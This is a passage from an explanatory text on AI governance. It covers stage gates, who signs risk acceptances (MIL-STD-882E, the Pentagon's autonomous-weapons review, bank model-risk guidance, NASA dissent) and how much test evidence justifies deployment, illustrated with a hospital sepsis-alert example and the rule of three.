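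The design and data gate comes before training. The team has to defend its choice of past patients and its definition of sepsis. If it took its examples from billing codes, the model might learn to overlook the kinds of cases that doctors had missed. The patient representative objects that patients who need an interpreter often have less detailed notes. The chair lets the team build the model on condition that the team reports results for these patients separately.

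At validation, the team tests the first version of the model on a large set of past records. The model finds 87% of cases overall, which meets the first criterion. But it finds 89% among patients who speak the hospital's main language and only 81% among those who need an interpreter. The gap is 8 points, so the chair sends the model back to the design stage. If the team had reported only the overall average, nobody at the gate would have seen the problem.

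The team adds more records from patients who need an interpreter and relies less on written notes. The second version finds 86% of cases overall, 87% in the larger group and 83% in the smaller, so the gap is now 4 points. It raises a false alert for 15% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients on the planned pilot wards, 60 of whom have sepsis, it would find about 52 cases (0.86 × 60) and raise about 141 false alerts (0.15 × 940). That is 193 alerts in total, or 3.7 per case found, which is within the limit of 5.

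The statistician objects that 83% is below the 85% target, but the first criterion covers all patients together, so the model meets it as written. The chair could add a minimum for each group, but changing the criteria after seeing the results would set a bad precedent, even if the change made them stricter. The chair passes the model to the pilot gate, records the objection and requires any pilot to track the smaller group separately. Reliably measuring a gap of a few points would take far more than 60 cases.

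The chief medical officer then decides whether ward staff may see the alerts. The risk acceptance states that the alert will miss about 8 of every 60 cases and that staff must keep checking patients who have no alert. Nurses on the pilot wards can object to the training or the workload, and the nurse in charge can switch the alert off. On the hospital's general wards, the software runs silently, calculating alerts without showing them to anyone.

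Silent running matters because results on live data can differ from results on past records. *DEPLOYR* reports that researchers used it at Stanford Health Care to test 12 models that predict laboratory results. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes Duke's framework, which includes silent running as one of four phases.

The general wards have only 20 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients. The same model finds about 17 of them and raises about 147 false alerts. That is 164 alerts, or about 9.6 for each case found, almost twice the limit. The chief medical officer holds the expansion and lets the pilot wards continue.

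The model has the same detection and false alarm rates on both kinds of ward, but sepsis is rarer on the general wards. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, the number of alerts per case found is 1 + 0.15(1 − *p*) / (0.86*p*). This number is 5 or less only where at least 42 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. To pass on the general wards without finding fewer cases, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 15% to about 7%.

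The hospital has a reasonable case for expanding anyway. For every 1,000 patients, nurses on the general wards would answer fewer alerts overall than nurses on the pilot wards (164 compared with 193), and the software would still identify 17 people with a dangerous illness. Ward managers could reply that these nurses have more patients each and would soon stop responding. The hospital may decide that 10 alerts per case is acceptable on the general wards. The chief medical officer would then have to sign a new limit and explain the change, whereas the bank in the earlier loan example could raise its risk limit without explanation.

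### Gate designs on paper and in use

Two papers from 2026 describe AI gates in comparable detail, one relying mainly on automated thresholds and the other on a review board. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) places three gates at each of four stages: data, training, deployment and monitoring. A metric gate compares test results with numerical thresholds, a governance gate covers legal duties, consent and human approval, and an eco gate limits carbon emissions and water use. The gates run inside the software that builds and releases models, so a failed check automatically blocks the next step. Each check leaves a signed record of the measured value, the threshold and the decision, which makes traceability the strongest part of the design.

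Catapang also matches the gates to obligations in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and to NIST's four functions. The table shows the metric and governance gates.

| Stage | Governance gate: EU AI Act | Governance gate: NIST | Metric gate: EU AI Act | Metric gate: NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data governance, documentation | Map, Measure, Govern | Bias, data quality | Measure, Manage |
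| Training | Human oversight, records | Govern, Manage | Accuracy and robustness tests | Measure, Manage |
| Deployment | Transparency, human involvement | Govern, Manage | Safety tests before release | Measure, Manage |
| Monitoring | Monitoring after release, incidents | Govern, Manage | Triggers for drift and harm | Measure, Manage |

Three of the four eco gates go beyond the Act's minimum, and Catapang labels them organisational policy.

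This crosswalk could save work for an organisation that uses both texts, since one test report may serve both. But it is only a rough guide, because Catapang matches the gates by general purpose and not article by article. Passing them all would not establish compliance with the Act. A hospital can't tell from the entry "Govern" whether it has met GOVERN 2.3, NIST's outcome on executive responsibility. The crosswalk also has no row for redress, although Catapang suggests a portal for reporting harm elsewhere in the paper.

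One of Catapang's examples also shows how exact a threshold has to be. A customer service chatbot recommends refunds in 65% of cases for one group and 55% for another, a gap of 0.10. Catapang would flag this result under a threshold of "> 0.1", but 0.10 is not greater than 0.1, so the chatbot would pass under the rule as written. A larger problem, which Catapang acknowledges, is that organisations might choose permissive thresholds to avoid blocking their own products. To address this, Catapang proposes written justification with independent review.

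De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, give a board of people the main role. They consider a security team that uses AI to write searches of an organisation's computer records for signs of an attack. These searches can't alter the records, but they can expose private data, run up large bills or mislead an analyst. An engineering review board makes the decisions at three gates:

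- Gate 0 opens an offline trial. The board needs the system's architecture, the limits on its data, material for analysing threats and a package that lets others reproduce the tests.
- Gate 1 opens a pilot in which trained analysts use the AI on limited live data. The board needs read-only access, a list of permitted data sources, a monitoring plan and criteria for success.
- Gate 2 opens controlled everyday use. The board needs the pilot's results, reports on cost and speed, complete audit logs, a chart of who is accountable and an acceptance of the residual risk.

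Missing logs, unresolved privacy concerns or the lack of a way to reverse the deployment are each enough to stop the project.

The review board is stronger than Catapang's gates on named ownership, because an executive approves production use and the file includes an explicit risk acceptance. The design also limits what each result can justify, so success on artificial data can support a pilot but not a claim that the AI works in a real security team. It is weaker on independent challenge. The seven roles in the operating model cover executives, security, data and AI governance, but none represents the employees whose email subject lines and typed commands the AI may search.

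Neither paper reports results. Catapang has published a plan for measuring how often the gates block safe systems and let risky ones through. De La Cruz and colleagues plan to compare their design with analysts working by hand, a fixed library of searches, and AI without these controls. Nemteanu and colleagues had planned a pilot on two projects when they published their framework. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (Rauh, Süner and colleagues, 2025) proposes one approval gate before full development of factory AI and another before release. Its case study is still to come.

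Duke has more practical experience. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke had been adding models to its framework since January 2021 and had 52 by publication. Duke Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* names the two co-chairs of the committee in charge: a vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer for health technology. A hospital can evidently run gates for dozens of models at once, but the number of models doesn't show how many dangerous ones the gates caught or whether patients did better.

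### Redress needs another forum

Redress comes after the harm that gates are meant to prevent. Suppose a nurse relies on the alert, and one of the patients whose sepsis it misses suffers organ failure as a result. The patient may not know that the software exists. If the family finds out and complains to the AI committee, its members will be judging their own decision to approve a model with an 86% detection rate.

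Chaturvedi and colleagues describe layers of developers, staff and managers who answer for the system. Outside these layers are affected people and regulators, the forums to which the organisation answers. Enforcement and redress received the least attention of any dimension of accountability in the 122 studies they reviewed.

A gate can make redress easier to get. Before full use, the chief medical officer can require a notice to patients, logs that let an investigator reconstruct what the alert did for a particular patient, and a complaints office that does not report to the project. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends reporting routes for patients and frontline staff, and forwarding serious incidents to manufacturers and authorities. If the hospital denies doing anything wrong, the family will still need a court, an ombudsman or another outside body to decide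 the matter.

Adding patients to the committee helps with independent challenge more than with redress. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* includes patient members among the recommendations that at least two published frameworks share. In the sepsis example, the patient representative's objection before training led the team to measure a gap that it might otherwise have missed. But a representative who took part in the approval can't later judge it independently.

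Public contestation is broader than either. Some people may object to any automated monitoring of patients, or think the hospital should spend the money on more nurses. Better test results won't resolve these objections, and a committee that reviews software has no authority over the staffing budget. The hospital's board, a health authority or elected representatives would have to consider the objections, and might end the project even if it had met every acceptance criterion.

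### Evidence that comes after the decision

Gates also fit badly with the timing of many governance requirements. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) sort 33 provisions from the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 by the point in a model's life where each applies. They distinguish decision-shaping provisions, which govern choices such as what data to train on, from evidence-producing provisions, which require documents, logs or reports. Ten of the 11 provisions that apply to preparing data and building the model are decision-shaping, and all 22 that apply from the handover for distribution onwards are evidence-producing.

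An organisation could therefore meet every later requirement even if nobody outside had checked the basic choices it made first. Even inside the organisation, model builders depend on the data team's records of the data's origins and biases. Batzolis and colleagues find no external mechanism that checks whether those records are complete before the builders use them.

The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive. They also describe the EU's rules for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, but count two of those rules among the 11 early provisions. At most 9 of the 11 can therefore be decision-shaping. Their late group includes the Act's requirement for human oversight, which arguably also shapes decisions, since developers must design a system so that a person can override it. Even with these corrections, most early provisions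 would shape decisions and most late ones would produce evidence.

A complete evidence package can arrive too late to be of much use. If the hospital had only one gate, just before full use, the committee would have learned of the 8-point gap after the team had chosen its data, trained the model and perhaps promised a launch date. Retraining a small sepsis model might take a few weeks, but retraining a large language model can take months and cost a great deal. Gatekeepers who discover a flaw that late will therefore be under pressure to add a warning or a filter and approve the model anyway. A gate before training can still change the choice of data, especially if the evidence package describes the options the team rejected.

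Organisations that buy AI rarely get this chance. Batzolis and colleagues note that deployers usually can't see the decisions a developer made earlier. If the hospital bought its sepsis alert from a vendor, its design and data gate would become a purchasing decision. The hospital could ask how the vendor defined sepsis and how well the alert works for patients who need an interpreter, and refuse to buy without good answers.

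## Who may accept the risk?

The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, also affects decisions about risk. Suppose a self-driving supply truck on a military base hits and kills a soldier. The engineer reported the software's error rate accurately. The tester ran the agreed tests, the project manager relied on the results, and a committee followed the manager's recommendation. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the decision.

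A partial remedy is to have one named person accept each residual risk and to require a more senior signature for larger risks. A senior official can usually delay a project or pay for a redesign, while a project manager with a deadline may be able to do neither. Sending every risk to senior officials wouldn't work, because they would soon be signing acceptances they hadn't read.

### The military's risk matrix

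The US military has a detailed version of this rule. Under MIL-STD-882E, its standard for system safety, a programme's staff list a system's hazards, such as a truck failing to detect a person in the dark. They rate each hazard by how severe and how likely the resulting accident would be. The 2012 edition has four severity categories, which also cover environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
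|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

There are six probability levels, including one for hazards that can no longer occur. The standard describes the levels in words, and an appendix suggests numbers for them. The staff then look up severity and probability in a matrix, which gives one of four risk levels.

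| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

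The risk level determines who has to sign. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation to defence engineers, lists the acceptance authorities under the Pentagon's purchasing rules:

- Low and medium risks: the programme manager, who runs the project.
- Serious risks: an official at the level of programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes.
- High risks: the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official of the Army, the Navy or another part of the department.

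The official accepting the risk must sign before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree beforehand. Gill advises that this person should be of similar rank to the official. The official can still refuse a risk that the users are willing to take.

Suppose the truck's developers estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that any one truck will kill somebody during its working life. A death is catastrophic and the probability is remote, so the risk is serious and a programme executive officer may accept it. Once the trucks are in service, soldiers report a series of near misses in heavy rain, and analysts raise the estimate to 2 in 1,000. That makes the probability occasional and the risk high. The earlier acceptance no longer covers it, so the component acquisition executive must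 accept the new risk if the trucks are to keep running. Under the standard's wording, which AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* reproduces, someone must accept the revised risk when accident reports or user feedback show that a known risk is higher or lower than people thought.

MIL-STD-882E no longer uses the term "residual risk". Gill explains that its drafters dropped it because Pentagon policy had begun to specify when someone must accept a risk. The standard now refers to "event risk", meaning the risk from one configuration of the system during one event, such as a test, a demonstration or entry into service. A truck might need one acceptance for trials on an empty track and another before it drives among soldiers. This suits stage gates because an acceptance at one gate doesn't carry over to the next if the risk has grown.

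The standard is still based on the 2012 edition, with amendments. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version of September 27, 2023, as the most current. The following month, Hales's *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (2023) presented the change alongside the Pentagon's plan for reducing harm to civilians.

A risk's rating in the matrix depends partly on how the programme counts accidents and divides hazards, so the matrix is less objective than it looks. A programme can count accidents over the life of one truck, over miles driven or over some other exposure, and the choice can change who must sign for the risk. If each truck has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, a fleet of 500 has about a 5% chance of at least one such accident, assuming the accidents are independent. The risk is rated serious for one truck but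 high for the fleet. Splitting a hazard can lower the rating. A team could divide a 2 in 1,000 risk of death into four separate causes, each with a probability of 5 in 10,000, and so turn one high risk into four serious ones.

The catastrophic category also has no upper limit. A 1 in 2 million chance of killing 10,000 people is catastrophic but improbable, so it counts as a medium risk and a programme manager may accept it. The expected number of deaths is 0.005, which is 50 times that of the original truck hazard (0.0001), yet accepting the truck hazard requires a more senior signature. The standard allows a programme to use a different matrix if its part of the department formally approves one. An AI developer worried about thousands of deaths would certainly need to add categories at the top.

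Probability estimates are particularly doubtful for software, so MIL-STD-882E rates software partly by how much control it has over a hazard. Software that can cause a catastrophe without anyone being able to intervene needs the most demanding analysis and testing. If the developers leave that work unfinished, they must record the software's contribution as a high risk. This is a sensible rule for AI in general, because it prevents a team from keeping the decision with a lower-ranking official by leaving tests undone.

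### Senior review of autonomous weapons

For some autonomous weapons, the decision is made at an even higher level. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Such a weapon must pass two gates unless an exemption applies.

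Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also stop or prompt an operator for input if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. The programme needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

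Before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. By then the programme must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures. It must also have trained the operators, set up monitoring, completed the legal review and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, it must go through both gates again.

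Requiring three approvals reintroduces the problem of many hands, but in a much milder form, since anyone can look up who held the three posts and each of them could have refused. A bigger weakness is that the directive sets no numerical limit on risk. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

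Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only objects.
- Weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
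- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver.

By 2019, seven years after the first version, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo the senior review. There is a reasonable case for the exemptions. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a volley of missiles, and navies have used automatic defences against them for decades. An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the normal purchasing process. Under the 2023 version, the department's purchasing guidance should also require a written record of the decision that the weapon is exempt. On this view, no weapon had needed the senior review because the United States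 was mostly building weapons that either left the choice of targets to people or had a narrow defensive use.

A less comfortable explanation is that programmes were avoiding the review. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department regarded it as "a de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems. If programmes limited a weapon's autonomy to avoid the review, then it influenced designs without being carried out. If they only described their weapons in a way that fitted an exemption, it achieved very little. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, or what the reviewers have done since. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

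The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the easiest to stretch. It lets software find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. An operator who approves 50 suggestions in a few minutes has still formally selected the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-driven "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would require a new definition and might bring more software to the gate.

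The rules are changing. When the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change". Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version seemed designed to make such weapons easier to bring into service. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. A new text may therefore already have replaced the 2023 version.

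DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported an early objection from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. He wrote to the defence secretary that a "compressed" timetable raised serious questions about whether the department had analysed the risks to its own troops. Annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but an organisation that can rewrite its own gate in 90 days could use the revision to weaken it.

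Congress could make that harder. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June 2026 that would write the existing review into law. The bill would also require human supervision, a way to halt the weapon and records of how it selects targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the Senate text's path to final passage uncertain.

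### Challenge and dissent

Even the most senior signatory relies on what other people report. Requiring more senior signatures for higher risks also gives a project team a reason to underestimate the risk, since it's usually quicker to get a signature from someone nearby than from the top of the department. Someone outside the team therefore has to check the estimate.

The Institute of Internal Auditors describes a common way to organise this in its Three Lines Model, revised in 2020. The managers who deliver a product or service are the first line, and they own its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance are the second line, and they advise those managers and challenge their judgements. Internal auditors are the third line. They are independent of management and report to the board on whether the arrangement works. For the truck, a safety specialist from outside the programme might dispute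 the estimate of 1 in 10,000, and an auditor might later check whether the programme ever changes its estimates when specialists object.

An organisation chart of this kind doesn't guarantee that the challenge is any good. American bank regulators addressed this problem in their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve called its guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the earlier example of a bank's loan model, a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives. A lawyer with no statistical training may have the right incentives but miss the flaw, and a good statistician whose reports nobody has to answer will find the flaw but not get it fixed.

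The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the regulators issued jointly. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and describes it in similar terms. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. They generally validate a model before its first use, which makes validation a kind of gate. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation, while limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception resembles the Pentagon's waiver, but the guidance doesn't name a senior person who must approve it.

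The new guidance is weak in other respects. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it would cover a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that advises the loan officer. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. The guidance also defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences and focuses mainly on the bank's own losses and mistakes, so a reviewer could follow it closely without considering what happens to applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

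Appointed reviewers won't notice everything. An engineer on the truck project may know that a sensor fails in the rain, and may have already lost the argument with the project manager. NASA, which launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after a contractor's engineers had objected, has a formal procedure for such disagreements. Under its rules for space flight projects, someone who disagrees with a decision can come to agree with it, support it despite the disagreement, or register a formal dissent. The dissenter decides whether the matter is important enough for a formal dissent.

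The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations, and take this to the next level of management. A dissenter still dissatisfied can appeal further up, eventually to the head of NASA, and the final decision goes on record. NASA prefers to resolve a dissent before anyone acts on the disputed decision. The project manager may go ahead at risk during the dispute if that seems best for the project, but the next level of NASA's technical authorities, who are independent of the project, must know about it.

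The main benefit is that a manager can't dismiss an objection by ignoring it, because someone less invested in the original decision has to read both sides and answer. The procedure still relies on people being willing to use it, and an engineer may reasonably fear that going over the boss's head will harm their career. If a company has had no formal dissents in five years, its staff may have agreed about everything important, or they may have been afraid to object, so it would be worth asking them privately.

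NASA also seeks the consent of the people who will bear a safety risk, such as the crew of a spacecraft. The user representative in the military's system has a similar role. Neither arrangement gives bystanders much say. A soldiers' representative can speak for troops who work near the truck, but the people who live along its route have no representative. Most people whom an AI system might harm don't have one either.

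### The risk of a scapegoat

If one named person must accept the risk, an organisation might use that person as a scapegoat while the people who controlled the project escape blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a human operator is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A safety officer could end up in the same position if hundreds of people have built a model, the chief executive has already announced its launch date, and the officer gets a short summary of the tests the night before. The officer's signature would then be a misleading record of who accepted the risk.

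Military practice has some of this problem. If the truck's risk turns out to be higher than expected, the alternative to accepting it is to "ground the fleet" until engineers have fixed every vehicle. Gill observes that this is generally unacceptable to the people who need the equipment for their missions, so an official can refuse in theory but will find it very hard in practice. Gill's solution is to accept the risk for a specified period, during which the programme must find the money, make the repairs, and warn and train the people who use the trucks. This gives the official a realistic option between accepting the risk indefinitely and grounding the fleet, and a date on which to check what the programme has done.

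Commanders who use autonomous weapons may be even more exposed. According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the June memorandum keeps commanders at every level "personally accountable" for their obligations. A commander can reasonably answer for sending a weapon into a crowded area against its instructions, but didn't write the targeting software or judge its test results. If the weapon attacks an ambulance because of a flaw that the senior reviewers should have found, those reviewers should have to explain why they approved it.

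The usual reply to the scapegoat objection is that the signatory must have authority, information and resources. Authority means that the signatory can refuse, delay or attach conditions without losing their job. The information has to include objections as well as results, and the signatory should be able to question the testers without going through the project manager. Resources are easy to forget. For example, the Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The head of the office would then have a clear duty but little ability to carry it out.

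This reply is convincing as long as organisations treat it as a condition for a valid acceptance. If a safety officer lacks the authority to move the launch date, the person who has it should sign. The inquiry also shouldn't end with the signature. The signatory answers for accepting the risk on the evidence available, while an engineer who concealed a failed test answers for concealing it. Keeping the names of those who supplied and reviewed the evidence lets a forum distinguish these responsibilities.

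A more senior signatory has more control, but often also stands to gain more from going ahead. In an AI company, whether the final approver is a chief executive or a committee of executives, the people with the most power to stop a release may also own a great deal of stock. Independent reviewers can make it harder for approvers to fudge their reasoning, but reviewers who work for the same company can't remove the conflict of interest, which is one argument for requiring outside approval.

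## How much evidence is enough to pass?

Someone with full authority to refuse a risk still has to decide what evidence would justify accepting it. They have to judge separately how much risk is acceptable and how sure they must be that the system's risk is below that level. For example, a hospital might accept one wrong dose in 10,000 from a dosing program and still reject a program that got all 50 of its test doses right, because 50 tests can't show that errors are that rare.

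*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains two terms in ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and self-driving software. The standard uses "acceptance criterion" narrowly, to mean the limit on risk itself. A "validation target" is the test result that would show that the car meets that limit.

The standard's example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes for no reason. False braking must be no more common than the rear-end collisions that human drivers already cause. If human drivers caused one such collision every million miles, the limit would be one false braking per million miles, and the validation target might be three million miles of test driving without any.

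A company can weaken a gate by announcing a strict limit but accepting very little evidence of meeting it, or by collecting a lot of evidence about a limit that is too loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's published policy on severe risks has no quantified confidence level or safety margin, so outsiders can't tell how sure the company has to be.

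### Standards of acceptable risk

Regulators and industries use five main standards for how much risk is acceptable. They differ most when evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new technology.

| Standard | A project may proceed if | Whom thin evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The risk is below a set number | People at risk, if the developer has to prove it |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth | People at risk, because the developer must justify leaving a safeguard out |
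| No worse than the existing alternative | The risk is no higher than that of whatever the system replaces | The existing alternative, if the newcomer has to prove it |
| Benefits outweigh harms | The expected benefits exceed the expected harms | Usually the developer, because benefits tend to appear sooner than rare harms |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | The remaining risk is one that a reasonable person would accept | Whoever decides what is reasonable, often the developer |

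A fixed limit is easy to state but can be much harder to check. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds the operator of a nuclear site responsible for it until leftover radioactivity poses a yearly risk of death below one in a million to the most exposed person. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) points out that severe accidents are so rare that there is little data for estimating their probability. When data is scarce, the burden of proof matters as much as the limit. Missing data keeps a plant closed if the operator must show that the risk is below the limit, but lets it stay open if the regulator must show that the risk is above it.

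The main British standard for safety at work, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that a company must adopt a safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not be.

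ALARP is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a safeguard only when its benefits exceed its costs. For high risks, ONR starts from a disproportion factor of 10, though it judges each case separately. If a safeguard would prevent £1 million in harm, an ordinary analysis would justify spending up to £1 million on it, and a factor of 10 would justify up to £10 million. But ALARP by itself doesn't limit the total risk. A very dangerous activity could meet it if every remaining safeguard were prohibitively expensive, which is one reason to combine it with a fixed limit. ONR also has numerical targets for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

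A standard can be too strict to be useful. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happened when the Commission insisted on a similar rule for medical devices. The bodies that certify devices became unsure where a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. This is bad for accountability because nobody can question a trade-off they never see. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness under which companies disclose these trade-offs, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

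Comparing a new system with the one it replaces avoids arguments about absolute numbers, but someone still has to choose the benchmark. Self-driving cars often have to be at least as safe as cars with human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that a developer could instead compare them only with unimpaired drivers, which would be a harder benchmark to beat. A car could also have a lower overall death rate while putting pedestrians at greater risk. Some AI systems do things that nothing did before, so there is no existing alternative to compare them with.

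Weighing benefits against harms can justify an early release. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that self-driving cars improve faster once they are on the road, and that waiting until they are nearly flawless could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. The argument is fairly strong for cars because road users as a group both bear the risk and gain from safer driving, but it is much weaker when a company and its customers get the benefits and other people get hurt.

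The car industry usually defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk." This definition can fit any of the other four standards, depending on what the decision-maker considers reasonable. The developer is usually the one who decides, until a regulator or court disagrees.

### The rule of three

A gatekeeper's confidence in a system should depend partly on how many tests it has passed. Suppose the system has the same probability *p* of failing each of *n* independent tests. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A perfect record is unlikely if *p* is high, so it is evidence against high values of *p*.

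The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the system before the tests.

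Three hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. At that rate, a system used a million times would fail about 10,000 times. To support a limit of one failure per million uses, a team would need about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the team reports every run. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a team runs 14 separate sets of 300 tests on that system, there is about a 50% chance that at least one set will have no failures, and the team could submit only that set. Gatekeepers should therefore ask for a list of all runs, including abandoned ones.

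*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applies this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

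That figure depends heavily on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. At 99%, it would be about 422 million miles. The limit on deaths is the same in all three calculations.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" before release. Less serious outcomes are much easier to test because they happen more often. For reported injuries, the 275 million miles drops to 3.9 million.

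### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three applies only to the conditions in the tests. Suppose a team runs 300 clean tests of a chatbot, but 5% of real requests are of a kind the team never tested. The tests limit the failure rate to 1% on the other 95% of requests and set no limit on the rest. The overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or almost 6%. Another 10,000 tests of the familiar requests would barely lower this bound, whereas a few dozen tests of the missing kind might lower it a lot.

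Tests can also be less independent than they look. If the 300 tests are 30 questions, each worded 10 ways, a system that handles one wording will probably handle the other nine. The 300 tests may then provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the bound is about 10%.

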